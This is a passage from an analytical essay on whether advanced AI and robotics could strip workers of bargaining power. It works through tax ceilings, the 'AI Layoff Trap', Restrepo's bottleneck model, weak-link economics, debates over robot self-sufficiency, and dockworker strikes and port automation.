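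maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = *L* ÷ (1 + *εL*)

Here *L* is labour's share of national income, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income, and 18% when it earns 20%. Taxes on employees' pay and social contributions now raise about 15% of GDP in OECD countries, so governments could in principle still collect that much if labour's share fell from 60% to 20%. But they would have to take about three-quarters of all pay, and would surely turn to other taxes first.

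Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption while people remain the main consumers. Such taxes could protect government revenue without protecting people's bargaining power, because someone who lives on a state payment and pays sales tax out of it is only returning some of the state's money.

High taxes on work also encourage employers to replace workers, which would reduce the revenue from those taxes. As Irwin and colleagues explain, governments usually tax labour more heavily than capital, and AI counts as capital even when it does an employee's job. An employer may therefore save money by replacing an employee with AI, even if the AI is no cheaper before tax.

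### Do firms need customers with wages?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why competing firms might keep replacing workers even if this ruins their own customers, the consumers whose spending makes up about 70% of American GDP.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same job for 30, so the firm saves 70. The worker recovers 30 of the lost wages through a new job or benefits and ends up 70 poorer. Workers in this industry spend half their income on its products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that replaced the worker bears only 5 of that loss and its rivals bear the other 30.

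Some jobs are harder to hand over to AI than others. Suppose the cost of converting each job rises steadily from 0 for the easiest to 100 for the hardest. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full loss of 35 from the saving of 70 and stop once the next conversion cost 35, having replaced 35% of their staff. A firm that decides alone subtracts only its own loss of 5, so it continues until it has replaced 65%, whatever the others do.

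Firms and workers are both worse off when firms act alone than when they act together. For every 100 that the firms originally paid in wages, automation adds less than 2 to profits instead of about 6, and workers' income, including what they recover elsewhere, falls to about 55 instead of 76. If AI were more expensive, automation could even reduce the firms' combined profits. If AI cost 80 for each job that had paid 100, and conversion were free, each firm would still replace all its workers, because each replacement would save it 20 and reduce its own sales by only 5. But each replacement would reduce sales across the industry by 35, leaving the firms together 15 worse off.

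Firms as a group may therefore need customers with wages, but this gives an individual worker almost no leverage. In the first example, the worker's lost spending costs the employer 5, far less than the 70 it saves. An agreement among firms to limit automation would be fragile, since each would gain by breaking it. A universal basic income would support sales but not change any firm's choice, because the payments would arrive whether or not that firm automated. A tax on profits would not change the choice either, but a tax of 30 on each automated job would, because it would charge the firm for the sales its rivals lose.

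Lower wages could also stop firms from replacing workers. As pay fell towards the cost of running the AI, firms would save less by automating. Workers might then keep their jobs, but at wages only a little above that cost.

Owners' spending could replace workers' spending. In the first example, the damage to sales disappears if owners spend half their profits on the industry's products. If AI cost nothing to run, 35% would be enough, so cheaper AI would make the industry less dependent on workers as customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners would spend enough in practice. Drago and Laine think the economy could instead shift to producing what the powerful want, such as land, energy, security or a colony on Mars. In that case, café chains would fail for lack of customers while energy companies grew richer.

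The model covers one industry at one moment and holds demand from elsewhere fixed. Its conclusion also reverses if displaced workers find better-paid jobs, because each firm would then automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the trap to be visible, and suggest looking for mass layoffs alongside falling profits. The model does show that workers cannot rely on firms' need for customers to protect them.

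### How much replacement would be enough?

Drago and Laine define "labor-replacing AI" as AI so much better, faster or cheaper at the vast majority of paid tasks that human work on them has almost no market value. The definition includes physical work, so it requires cheap, capable robots as well as software. On Cotra's scale, AI would have to be well past parity and close to supremacy in most sectors. *Gradual Disempowerment* sets an even broader condition, in which machines outcompete people in almost every role in society, including decision-making, art and companionship. Neither condition requires AI that wants power or could survive without humans.

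"The vast majority" could mean 80% of tasks or 99%, and the difference matters. But workers' bargaining power also depends on how much demand there is for the work AI can't do. Suppose AI takes over 90 of 100 equally large occupations. If the other ten need no more people than before, ten people will compete for every job, and employers will be able to choose among them. If a richer society wants ten times as much of the remaining work, everyone can still have a job.

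Good pay during the early years of automation may be poor evidence that workers' leverage is safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple simulation, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before it can do everything. Drago and Laine describe another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover. They also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a two in three chance before 2125.

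The tax route has no clear threshold either. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when a government's revenue sources look more like those of Norway, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Saudi Arabia than the OECD average. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in Congo. That range is wide, and we cannot tell from the revenue mix alone when citizens have lost their influence, because Norway and Congo get a similar share of revenue from natural resources, yet Norwegians live well and most Congolese are very poor.

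The view is more convincing as a claim about when the loss of leverage becomes general and hard to reverse than as a claim that people would keep all their leverage until AI had taken over most jobs. Neither work makes the second claim, and in pyramid replacement the losses begin with a hiring freeze. Even for the first claim, the percentage of tasks automated is a poor measure, because far more of the economy can depend on some jobs than on others. If the last ten occupations still done by people included building and repairing the machines, those workers could still demand a great deal.

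## The view that engineering and production work is decisive

On the view that engineering and production work is decisive, people keep their leverage as long as AI depends on them for energy, materials and machines, however many other jobs AI can do. Their leverage collapses when that dependence ends, even if millions of people still have other jobs.

### Work that growth depends on

The economist Pascual Restrepo makes this idea precise in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food, shelter and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, and the work of judges and perhaps academic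 economists.

Restrepo also lists logistics, decision-making, defence and policing as likely bottlenecks, so engineering and production are not unique in the theory. They come first in this view because they supply the machines that would do the other work. A government with robot soldiers would still depend on people if only people could build and repair the robots.

The definition concerns growth over the very long run, so it doesn't reliably show who could win a strike. Science is a bottleneck, but hardly anyone else would notice if every physicist stopped work for a month, whereas a month without judges would do visible harm.

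### How AI takes over every bottleneck

Restrepo's model starts with one equation for every task:

amount of the task done = human labour + (compute used ÷ *α*)

*α* is the amount of computing capacity, or compute, needed to match one unit of human labour at that task. If computers cannot do the task, *α* is infinite. For physical work, compute includes energy as well as computing capacity, and Restrepo assumes that computers can control the necessary machinery. Restrepo also assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every task, that total compute grows without limit, and that doubling the amount of every task done doubles output.

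If people do all power line repairs, and the number of repairs stays the same while compute keeps expanding other kinds of work, each extra repair becomes more valuable. Eventually it is worth more than the compute a robot would use to do it, and firms start using robots. The same happens with every bottleneck. It need not happen with handmade pottery, because the value of one more pot stays limited and may never cover the cost of the compute.

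Restrepo argues in lecture slides that comparative advantage would not keep AI out of the work people specialise in. According to the theory, even a country that is better at everything can gain from specialising and trading, so AI might make bread while people made wine. But the supply of bread would keep growing while the supply of wine could not. Once bread was plentiful and wine scarce, some of the computers making bread would be better used to make wine, so AI would end up making both.

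Once AI does some of every task, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. If someone does a repair that would have used 5 units of compute, those 5 units can do something else. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes a sum:

output = *A* × (compute + compute saved by people's work)

Here *A* is the amount one unit of compute can produce. Today people and machines depend on each other, as a driver and a lorry do, and either may produce nothing alone. In Restrepo's final economy, each can produce without the other, and total output is the sum of what the two produce.

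Suppose *A* is 1 and all human work together saves 1 unit of compute. With 1 unit of compute, the economy's output is 2, and it would fall by half if everyone stopped working. With 99 units, output is 100, and a stoppage would reduce it by 1%. Labour's share of income likewise falls from a half to 1%, and tends to zero as compute grows.

That could take a very long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, compute would have to grow at least 8 million-fold from its 2023 level before the work of 8 billion people was worth only 1% of output. If AI needed less compute than a brain, less growth would be required.

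### Higher wages without leverage

Workers earn 1 in both examples above, so their pay doesn't fall when their share does. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to. If the AI economy paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in a competitive economy that already makes the best use of everyone.

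Workers could use the zone as their outside option only if they had land, energy and equipment. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if these are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI firms for them. Restrepo replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own these resources as well as their labour, but this would not reassure someone who owns little.

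Even if wages rose, people would have almost no leverage over the owners of compute. In the example with 99 units of compute, the owners receive 99 whether or not anyone works, and strikers lose only their own pay of 1. If everyone stopped working, a government that taxed all income at the same rate would lose 1% of its revenue in that example, compared with half in the example with 1 unit. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

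Workers in the last human bottlenecks could do very well before then, because their scarce skill would be the only way to get something the economy needed more of. If a technical breakthrough then allowed AI to do the work, their pay would drop suddenly to the cost of the compute. The change would be smoother if AI could already do the work and firms were only waiting for enough compute. Strong bargaining power can therefore be a sign that people are doing the last step AI cannot do, and it may not last.

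### What the critics dispute

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, doubt that computers could replace every kind of work. People watch sport, for example, because humans are competing. But *Discussion* points out that growth could continue without human labour even if AI never learned to do everything, as long as it could do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. This makes the threat to workers' bargaining power greater, because athletes could keep their jobs without being able to hold up production by refusing to work.

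Scarce materials may be a bigger problem for the theory. If the economy needs rare earth minerals and AI cannot find substitutes, growth may slow no matter how much compute there is. That would give leverage to whoever owned the mines, but miners would share it only if the owners still needed their labor.

Thompson and colleagues are also less confident about wages. Restrepo's proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, so it does not show that workers would gain from going beyond today's partial automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of workers' jobs. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they might also pay workers less than their work was worth. Restrepo rules this out by assuming competitive markets.

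The critics also question how long compute can keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. But better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. The critics themselves report that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have done. Slow chip progress is therefore a reason to expect some delay, but not a permanent limit.

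### Why pay does not measure leverage

In Restrepo's final economy, workers' total pay equals the output lost if they stop. Today the two can be far apart. Take an economy with two inputs, and suppose the workers who supply one of them earn 5% of all income. The damage they can do depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If *L* is the fraction of these workers still at work, output as a fraction of its normal level is:

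1 ÷ (0.05/*L* + 0.95) when the elasticity is 0.5

(0.05√*L* + 0.95)² when the elasticity is 2

| Share of these workers who stop | Fall in output if they are hard to replace (0.5) | Fall in output if they are easy to replace (2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 31% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 83% | 8.8% |
| All | 100% | 9.8% |

The workers earn the same 5% in both columns. When a tenth of them stop working, output falls by about 0.5% in either case, as their pay would suggest. Pay reflects the value of slightly more or less of their work, so it is almost no guide to how much output would be lost if they all stopped.

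Organisation matters most where workers are hard to replace. In that column, a complete stoppage does about 20 times as much damage as a stoppage by half the workers. Even a poor substitute for the workers can help an employer a great deal. If machines could do just 10% of the work during a strike, the loss would fall from 100% to 31%. AI could therefore remove much of the leverage of workers in a bottleneck long before it could do their work well.

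Real industries differ in this way too. Baqaee and Farhi note in *Research Agenda* that American electricity production and Walmart both have sales worth about 3% of GDP, yet losing electricity would surely affect the economy differently from losing Walmart. A standard result measures an industry's importance by its sales. In work published in 2019, they extended it to large shocks, for which the structure of supply chains also matters.

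### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls hard-to-replace tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which should be higher, mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also reports that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this fall if computers had become abundant while the work that complements them had not.

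With weak links, even great progress in one area can raise output only modestly, because the people who do everything else still limit it. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI made that work infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI did the same for all cognitive labour, worth about a third of GDP, the gain would be less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

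Much then depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people had to do 5% of tasks forever, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which they got better at those tasks, and nearly all income would go to labour. If machines could do everything, all income would go to capital, as Restrepo expects. If the share of tasks done by people shrank towards zero without reaching it, capital's share of income could settle at about 36%. Growth figures may be of little use in predicting which of these will happen. In a simulation based on the past pace of automation in American business, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the three cases would diverge before 2060.

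Wages could stagnate even if people kept some tasks for a long time. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy that moves slowly towards full automation. In the model, long-run growth is explosive but wages stagnate.

Weak links support the claim that a few kinds of work can matter far more than others, but that work need not be in engineering or production. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. A shortage of carers could limit what people can enjoy, but it would not stop a chip plant from running.

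Weak links also make an economy fragile. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could do great harm by using AI to damage one link, for example by hacking the financial system. Workers who strike at a weak link could also disrupt far more than their own workplace.

Jobs can have weak links too. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who keeps the beat only most of the time. Economists call jobs with such weak links O-ring jobs, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models them by multiplying together the quality of each task.

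Suppose a technician has ten hours to divide between diagnosing faults and repairing them. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the job is the two qualities multiplied together. Five hours on each gives 25. A machine then becomes available that can do either task with a quality of 4. Its diagnosis is worse than the technician's five hours of work, but it leaves all ten hours for repairs, so the job is worth 40. The machine alone would achieve 16, so the technician adds 24. If the machine's quality rises to 8, the job is worth 80, but the machine alone would achieve 64, so the technician adds only 16. At a quality of 10, the technician adds nothing.

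Partial automation can therefore raise workers' income by making their remaining tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, measures of average exposure to AI overstate how many workers it will displace.

Good pay for the remaining technicians would not mean that workers in general were doing well. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes an economy close to full automation in which the number of human jobs and total labour income shrink together. Average pay in the remaining jobs need not collapse, even though most people no longer have a job.

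### Who would keep the machines running?

The theory leaves open how soon AI could do without people in power stations, mines and chip plants. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In their exchange, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the exchange, Lee visited a university where Starship's wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown, but the robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that maintenance and low profit margins slowed their adoption, since the robots needed no major breakthrough. Self-driving cars also took much longer than expected to go from handling 99% of situations to handling nearly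 all of them.

Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their brains, and that better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also heal a cut finger and keep working for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs within days. Lee acknowledges that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

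Repairs can give people leverage by creating new work that only they can do. Suppose a company has a million robots that each break down once a week, and one person can repair 25 a week. The company would need 40,000 repairers, and if they went on strike, most of the robots would stop within days. If each robot broke down only once a year, about 770 repairers would be enough, and the company would have months to replace them if they went on strike. More reliable robots would therefore reduce the repairers' bargaining power even if AI never learned to do repairs.

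Chip plants depend on a different kind of human work. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that prevent a problem on one particular machine. Workers with this tacit knowledge have marketplace and workplace power.

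Cotra expects companies to train AI on such knowledge because doing so would be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI might also work it out from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first. Lee questions how large the profit would be, since routine work in chip plants is probably automated already and replacing the remaining people might save their wages without producing more chips. Cotra replies that AI companies want chips faster than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is expanding. If a shortage of trained people holds back new plants, employers have a strong reason to automate the work that gives those people leverage.

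Mines and networks are hard to automate completely because the awkward tasks are scattered across many places. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone still has to be there to do the rest. Other people climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee expects companies to keep combining specialised machines with a few people, because a humanoid robot that could do the last 1% would often cost more than a person.

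### How far robots have come

According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026), factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. They installed more than 600,000 in 2025. Lee argues that these specialised robots still need people to bring them parts or fix them.

Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are rising quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025. TechNode (2026) put shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and said Chinese companies made more than 97% of them. In December, HumanoidMegaHub (2026) reported Counterpoint Research's estimate that more than 16,000 were shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the year so far.

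These figures don't show how much production work humanoids do. TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and producing data. The two counts may classify the same robots differently, since a robot that performs in a shop could count as either commercial or entertainment. In October, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reported that most humanoids were still in laboratories and showrooms. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Few humanoids seem to be doing the work that would make power stations or chip plants independent of people.

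TechNode also gave a forecast of 60,000 shipments for all of 2026. If that proved right and shipments then doubled every year, manufacturers would have shipped more than 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036. That would fit Cotra's timetable, but only if the robots were good enough to replace people and lasted long enough to be worth buying. The forecast implies slower growth than this, to 500,000 a year by 2030. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or more affordable robots, and does not think such a prototype exists yet.

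Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch. Both want to know how many humanoids companies make and how good they are, and Lee especially wants figures on cost and repairs. Cotra would also map the whole process of making and powering AI to find out which steps still need people, and how many people they need. If specialised robots took over more of those steps, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would still expect people to have an essential role until humanoids could do the work that specialised robots can't.

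### How many people would AI still need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks a future AI population could plausibly run on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are so varied and spread over so many places.

These people's leverage depends on how easily others could replace them, as well as on how many of them there are. The workers Lee imagines taking orders from AI through earpieces would need little skill. Even if AI needed 30 million of them, a world workforce of more than 3 billion could supply a hundred candidates for every job. They could stop production if they all refused together, like the car workers at General Motors, but any one of them would be easy to replace. A few thousand chip specialists could have more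 leverage than these millions, because their tacit knowledge would make them hard to replace.

People outside engineering and production would benefit only indirectly from that work still needing humans. They might train for it, or the specialists might strike on everyone's behalf. But specialists who can win high pay for themselves have less need of allies, and an employer can afford to pay a small group very well to keep working. Most people could therefore lose their own leverage decades before engineering and production stopped depending on human workers. If AI took over this work, even the specialists' support would no longer help much.

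## The view that logistics is decisive

Logistics, the work of moving and storing goods, employs far more people than chip-making, and many of its jobs take little training. *Global Solidarity on the Docks* puts the number of logistics workers in the United States at nearly six million. On the view that logistics is decisive, people have leverage as long as factories, shops and armies cannot get supplies without them, and they lose it when machines can load, carry and deliver almost everything.

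Firms have made themselves easier to disrupt by holding little stock. In March 2021 a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. About $9 billion of goods normally passes through the canal each day, and the delay caused shortages in ports around the world. Workers who refuse to unload ships can deliberately cause similar disruption.

### Seams and chokepoints

The historian John Womack sets out the strategists' case in *Labor Power and Strategy* (2023), a long interview followed by replies from ten labour organisers and academics. Womack argues that modern production joins many technologies and is weakest at the joins. He compares it to cloth, saying "it's much easier to tear it where there's a seam" (quoted in Moody, *In Search of Worker Strategy*, 2023). A dock joins ships to lorries, and a loading bay joins lorries to a warehouse. A join becomes a chokepoint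 when a lot of traffic has to pass through it and there is no easy way round.

Suppose a port adds 1 unit to a country's output, and factories that add 20 depend on parts that come through it. A long strike at the port would reduce output by 21. If the factories keep a month's supply of parts, a week-long strike wouldn't reduce their output. Workers at a chokepoint can therefore stop far more output than they produce, but only if they can stay on strike longer than the stocks last.

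This bargaining power depends little on skill. Womack's examples include the cleaners and maintenance workers without whom an office tower soon becomes unusable. The idea is close to Silver's workplace power, but it covers the whole supply chain instead of a single plant.

Womack took much of this view from John Dunlop, an American scholar of industrial relations. During the Second World War, Dunlop worked for the National War Labor Board, where his job was to prevent small unofficial strikes and he saw how much damage they could do. In 1949 he wrote that a strategic position meant the bargaining power a worker has because of their place in the production process, which was not the same as skill.

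Womack's other main influence, the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone, tried to measure this power. Perrone used Italy's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how far a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. Moody reports that workers in more disruptive positions had somewhat higher wages but were hardly more likely to strike. He suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to raise their pay. That would fit the bargaining model, in which an unused option can still change the outcome, but a link between position and wages doesn't prove that the threat raised pay.

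Womack also expects new technology to help workers find weak points. Using more technologies creates more places where one connects to another, and whenever a company changes its equipment, the people who operate it may come to understand the system better than the engineers do.

### Three days on the East Coast

On 1 October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at container ports from Maine to Texas. Ports on the East and Gulf coasts handle nearly half of the containerised goods that enter the United States, according to Marcus & Millichap's *East & Gulf Coast Dockworkers Strike* (2024). Wiseman (2025), in *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers*, puts the number of strikers at 45,000, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* puts it at 20,000. The resulting contract covers 24,000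 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. Even 45,000 strikers would be fewer than one in 3,000 American workers.

The strike ended after three days, when employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years. Under the *Master Contract* between USMX, the employers' alliance, and the union, the top hourly rate rose from $39 to $45 in the first year and will reach $63 in the last. A worker who missed three eight-hour shifts at the old top rate lost $936, which the first-year raise would make up in 156 hours of work. Someone who works 2,000 hours at the top rate in the final year will earn $48,000 more than at the old rate. Yearly estimates by S&P Global imply that the raises will cost employers more than $4.6 billion in total, assuming that total hours worked grow by about a third between 2023 and 2030.

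Yet the strike had probably done little lasting harm by the time employers gave in. NRF, the American retailers' federation, reported that importers had brought goods in early and sent some ships to the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union. Economists quoted by Wiseman thought a second strike, which the union threatened for January 2025, would damage the economy only if it lasted much more than a week. So employers seem to have paid mainly to avoid future losses. They could also afford a generous pay rise after a shipping boom, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from the workers' position.

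The two sides left automation until January. The contract they then agreed runs to September 2030 and includes these terms:

- Employers may not develop terminals or use container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- They may introduce other new technology only after agreeing staffing levels with the union. If talks fail, an arbitrator decides.
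- They may run cranes in the storage yard remotely, but each new one needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.
- Union members keep the work of maintaining cranes and other equipment.

These terms slow automation without stopping it. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has. Employers promised one extra job for each semi-automated crane, but conventional cranes would still provide more work.

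Dockworkers on the West Coast have weaker protection. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes a clause in their contract that bars the union from interfering with employers' use of labour-saving devices. Workers with a strong position at a chokepoint can win high pay without preventing automation, and high pay gives employers more reason to automate.

### Why position is not enough

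In *No Magic Bullet*, one of the ten replies to Womack, Fox-Hodess (2023) argues that workers cannot use a strategic position unless they are organised. Fox-Hodess began studying dockworkers' unions with a view close to Womack's and came to the opposite conclusion. Ports matter everywhere, but dockworkers' unions tend to be weak in countries where other unions are weak.

Colombia is the clearest case of dockworkers losing bargaining power even though ships still needed unloading. They had a powerful national union until the government privatised the ports in the early 1990s, which destroyed the union immediately. Three decades later, workers at Buenaventura, the largest port, were still struggling for recognition, in a country where paramilitary groups target union activists.

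Dockworkers in Portugal and Chile did much better. As a condition of its bailout, Portugal had agreed to let employers hire outside union-controlled labour pools, and its dockworkers struck repeatedly in 2013–14 to stop this. Unemployed people campaigned alongside them, and dockworkers at Algeciras in Spain refused to handle ships from Lisbon. In Chile, dockworkers held national strikes lasting weeks, and students helped them counter hostile news coverage and police violence. The Chilean government then helped negotiate a national agreement, and the dockworkers later struck in support of the students.

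Fox-Hodess explains that workers at a chokepoint need such allies more than most strikers do, because a port strike hurts many businesses and inconveniences the public. Governments therefore have a strong reason to break it and may be popular if they do. Allies make repression riskier for the government by turning an attack on the strikers into a wider political fight. In the United States, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets presidents halt some strikes. President George W. Bush used it against West Coast dockworkers in 2002. In 2024, President Biden chose not to use it against a port strike that business groups pressed him to end.

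Allies do not guarantee success either. Greek dockworkers at Piraeus had strong support from other unions and political groups but still lost their fight against privatisation. Union organisers gained access to London Gateway, a new British port, because foreign dockworkers threatened to refuse its ships, but the organisers had too few supporters inside the port to win recognition at first. These five disputes show that position alone can fail, but they don't establish how much each of the other factors contributes, especially since strong unions may find allies more easily.

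In *How Can Workers Organize Against Capital Today?*, Fong replies that Womack never thought workers could do without organisation. On Fong's reading, Womack thinks lasting solidarity grows when workers see how much their jobs depend on one another. If so, automation that removes those connections will weaken unions as well as strikes. If Fox-Hodess is right that organisation comes first, unions might survive automation and find other ways to apply pressure, but governments could also destroy workers' leverage without automating any jobs.

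The difference between American dockworkers and warehouse workers shows how much organisation matters within one country. Nearly all dockworkers belong to unions, but fewer than a tenth of warehouse and distribution centre workers do. Warehouse employers also depend on fast delivery, yet their workers have far worse pay and conditions than dockworkers.

Organised dockworkers can also use their position for political ends. On 30 October 2026, workers at 113 ports in 22 countries went on strike to protest against arms shipments and the deaths of seafarers in war zones, and to demand better pay, according to MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Continues Friday Against Arms Shipments* (2026). A government whose ports could run without dockworkers could supply a war without worrying about such a strike.

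### How far automation has gone

Automation is still uncommon in container ports. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some automation out of about 850 worldwide. These make up 9% of terminals but 14.7% of total terminal area, because large terminals gain more from automating. At 50 of the 76, automation is mostly limited to stacking containers in the yard. The most thoroughly automated terminals are few, but their number has grown fastest since 2021.

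China's transport ministry reported in June 2026 that the country had 60 automated terminals and expected more than 90 by 2030, according to the Chinese news site 中国网's *中国发布丨我国已经建成自动化码头60座 设备控制系统等打破国外技术垄断* (2026). This count includes terminals for cargo such as ore, so it can't be compared directly with the worldwide figure of 76 container terminals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in 凤凰网's *全球贸易的底层赛道，中国智慧港口技术出海记* (2026), thinks one important reason China is automating so quickly is that it has no independent unions able to slow or stop the work. So the speed of automation depends partly on workers' leverage, as well as affecting it.

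Driverless lorries have made the most progress inside ports, where routes are short and few other people use them. Long Beach Container Terminal in California has them, and the Chinese company Westwell has supplied some to Felixstowe, the busiest container port in Britain. Long-distance routes are harder. The American company Aurora began commercial trips without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the manufacturer's request. Even where the software can do all the driving, someone has to load the lorry, secure its cargo and deal with a burst tyre.

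Warehouses have far more robots. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million, about two for every three employees. They mostly carry goods around the building. In 2023 Moody found that Amazon still needed people to put items on shelves, pick and pack them, load and unload vehicles, and fix frequent technical faults. Moody disagrees with the researcher Nantina Vgontzas, who thinks Amazon's AI-directed system has largely cancelled the power workers might have because of their positions. Moody counted 20 strikes at Amazon's American sites in 2022, all short and involving only a minority of staff. Many won small concessions, which suggests that the workers had some leverage but not much.

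Delivery to the customer's door has changed least. Starship, whose slow spread Lee noticed, reported a fleet of about 2,700 delivery robots in autumn 2025, a tiny fraction of the number of human couriers. Pavement robots also cannot carry bulky goods such as washing machines upstairs.

### Where the chokepoints go

Rotterdam's early fully automated terminal received its first ship in December 2014, Fortune (2015) reported. But workers called lashers still fasten containers to ships and release them on arrival. In October 2025 about 700 lashers went on strike for higher pay, and soon no container ship could unload anywhere in the port. Lashers normally handle 17,000 full import containers a day, or about 24 for each striker, according to Maritime Professional's *Ship Backlog Grows Amidst Lashers' Strike at Rotterdam Port* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Container Ops Remain at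 Standstill as Lashers Extend Strike* (2025) lists the automated terminal's operator, APM, among those affected.

ITF's *Court intervenes in Rotterdam's biggest ever lasher strike* (2025) reports that about 25 ships were waiting offshore when a court suspended the strike for several days. The lashers could still stop the port after its cranes were automated, but the court's intervention bears out Fox-Hodess's warning about the state.

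Security guards had similar power in California in November 2026. About 250 of them threatened to strike at six terminals that handle more than half of the cargo at Los Angeles and Long Beach. They make up 2% of their union's workforce there (Schuler, 2026, *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach*). Employers had offered to raise full-time guards' average earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November, and the strike did not happen (Coglianese, 2026, *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal*).

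An employer could probably find 250 other people to do the port guards' work of checking passes and patrolling a terminal. The guards' strike threat was serious because thousands of dockworkers, clerks and foremen were likely to refuse to cross their picket lines. In October, *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals* (Schuler, 2026) listed Long Beach Container Terminal among the sites at risk. As machines do more of the port's other work, fewer people are left to walk out in sympathy, so automation could weaken the guards' bargaining power without replacing any of them.

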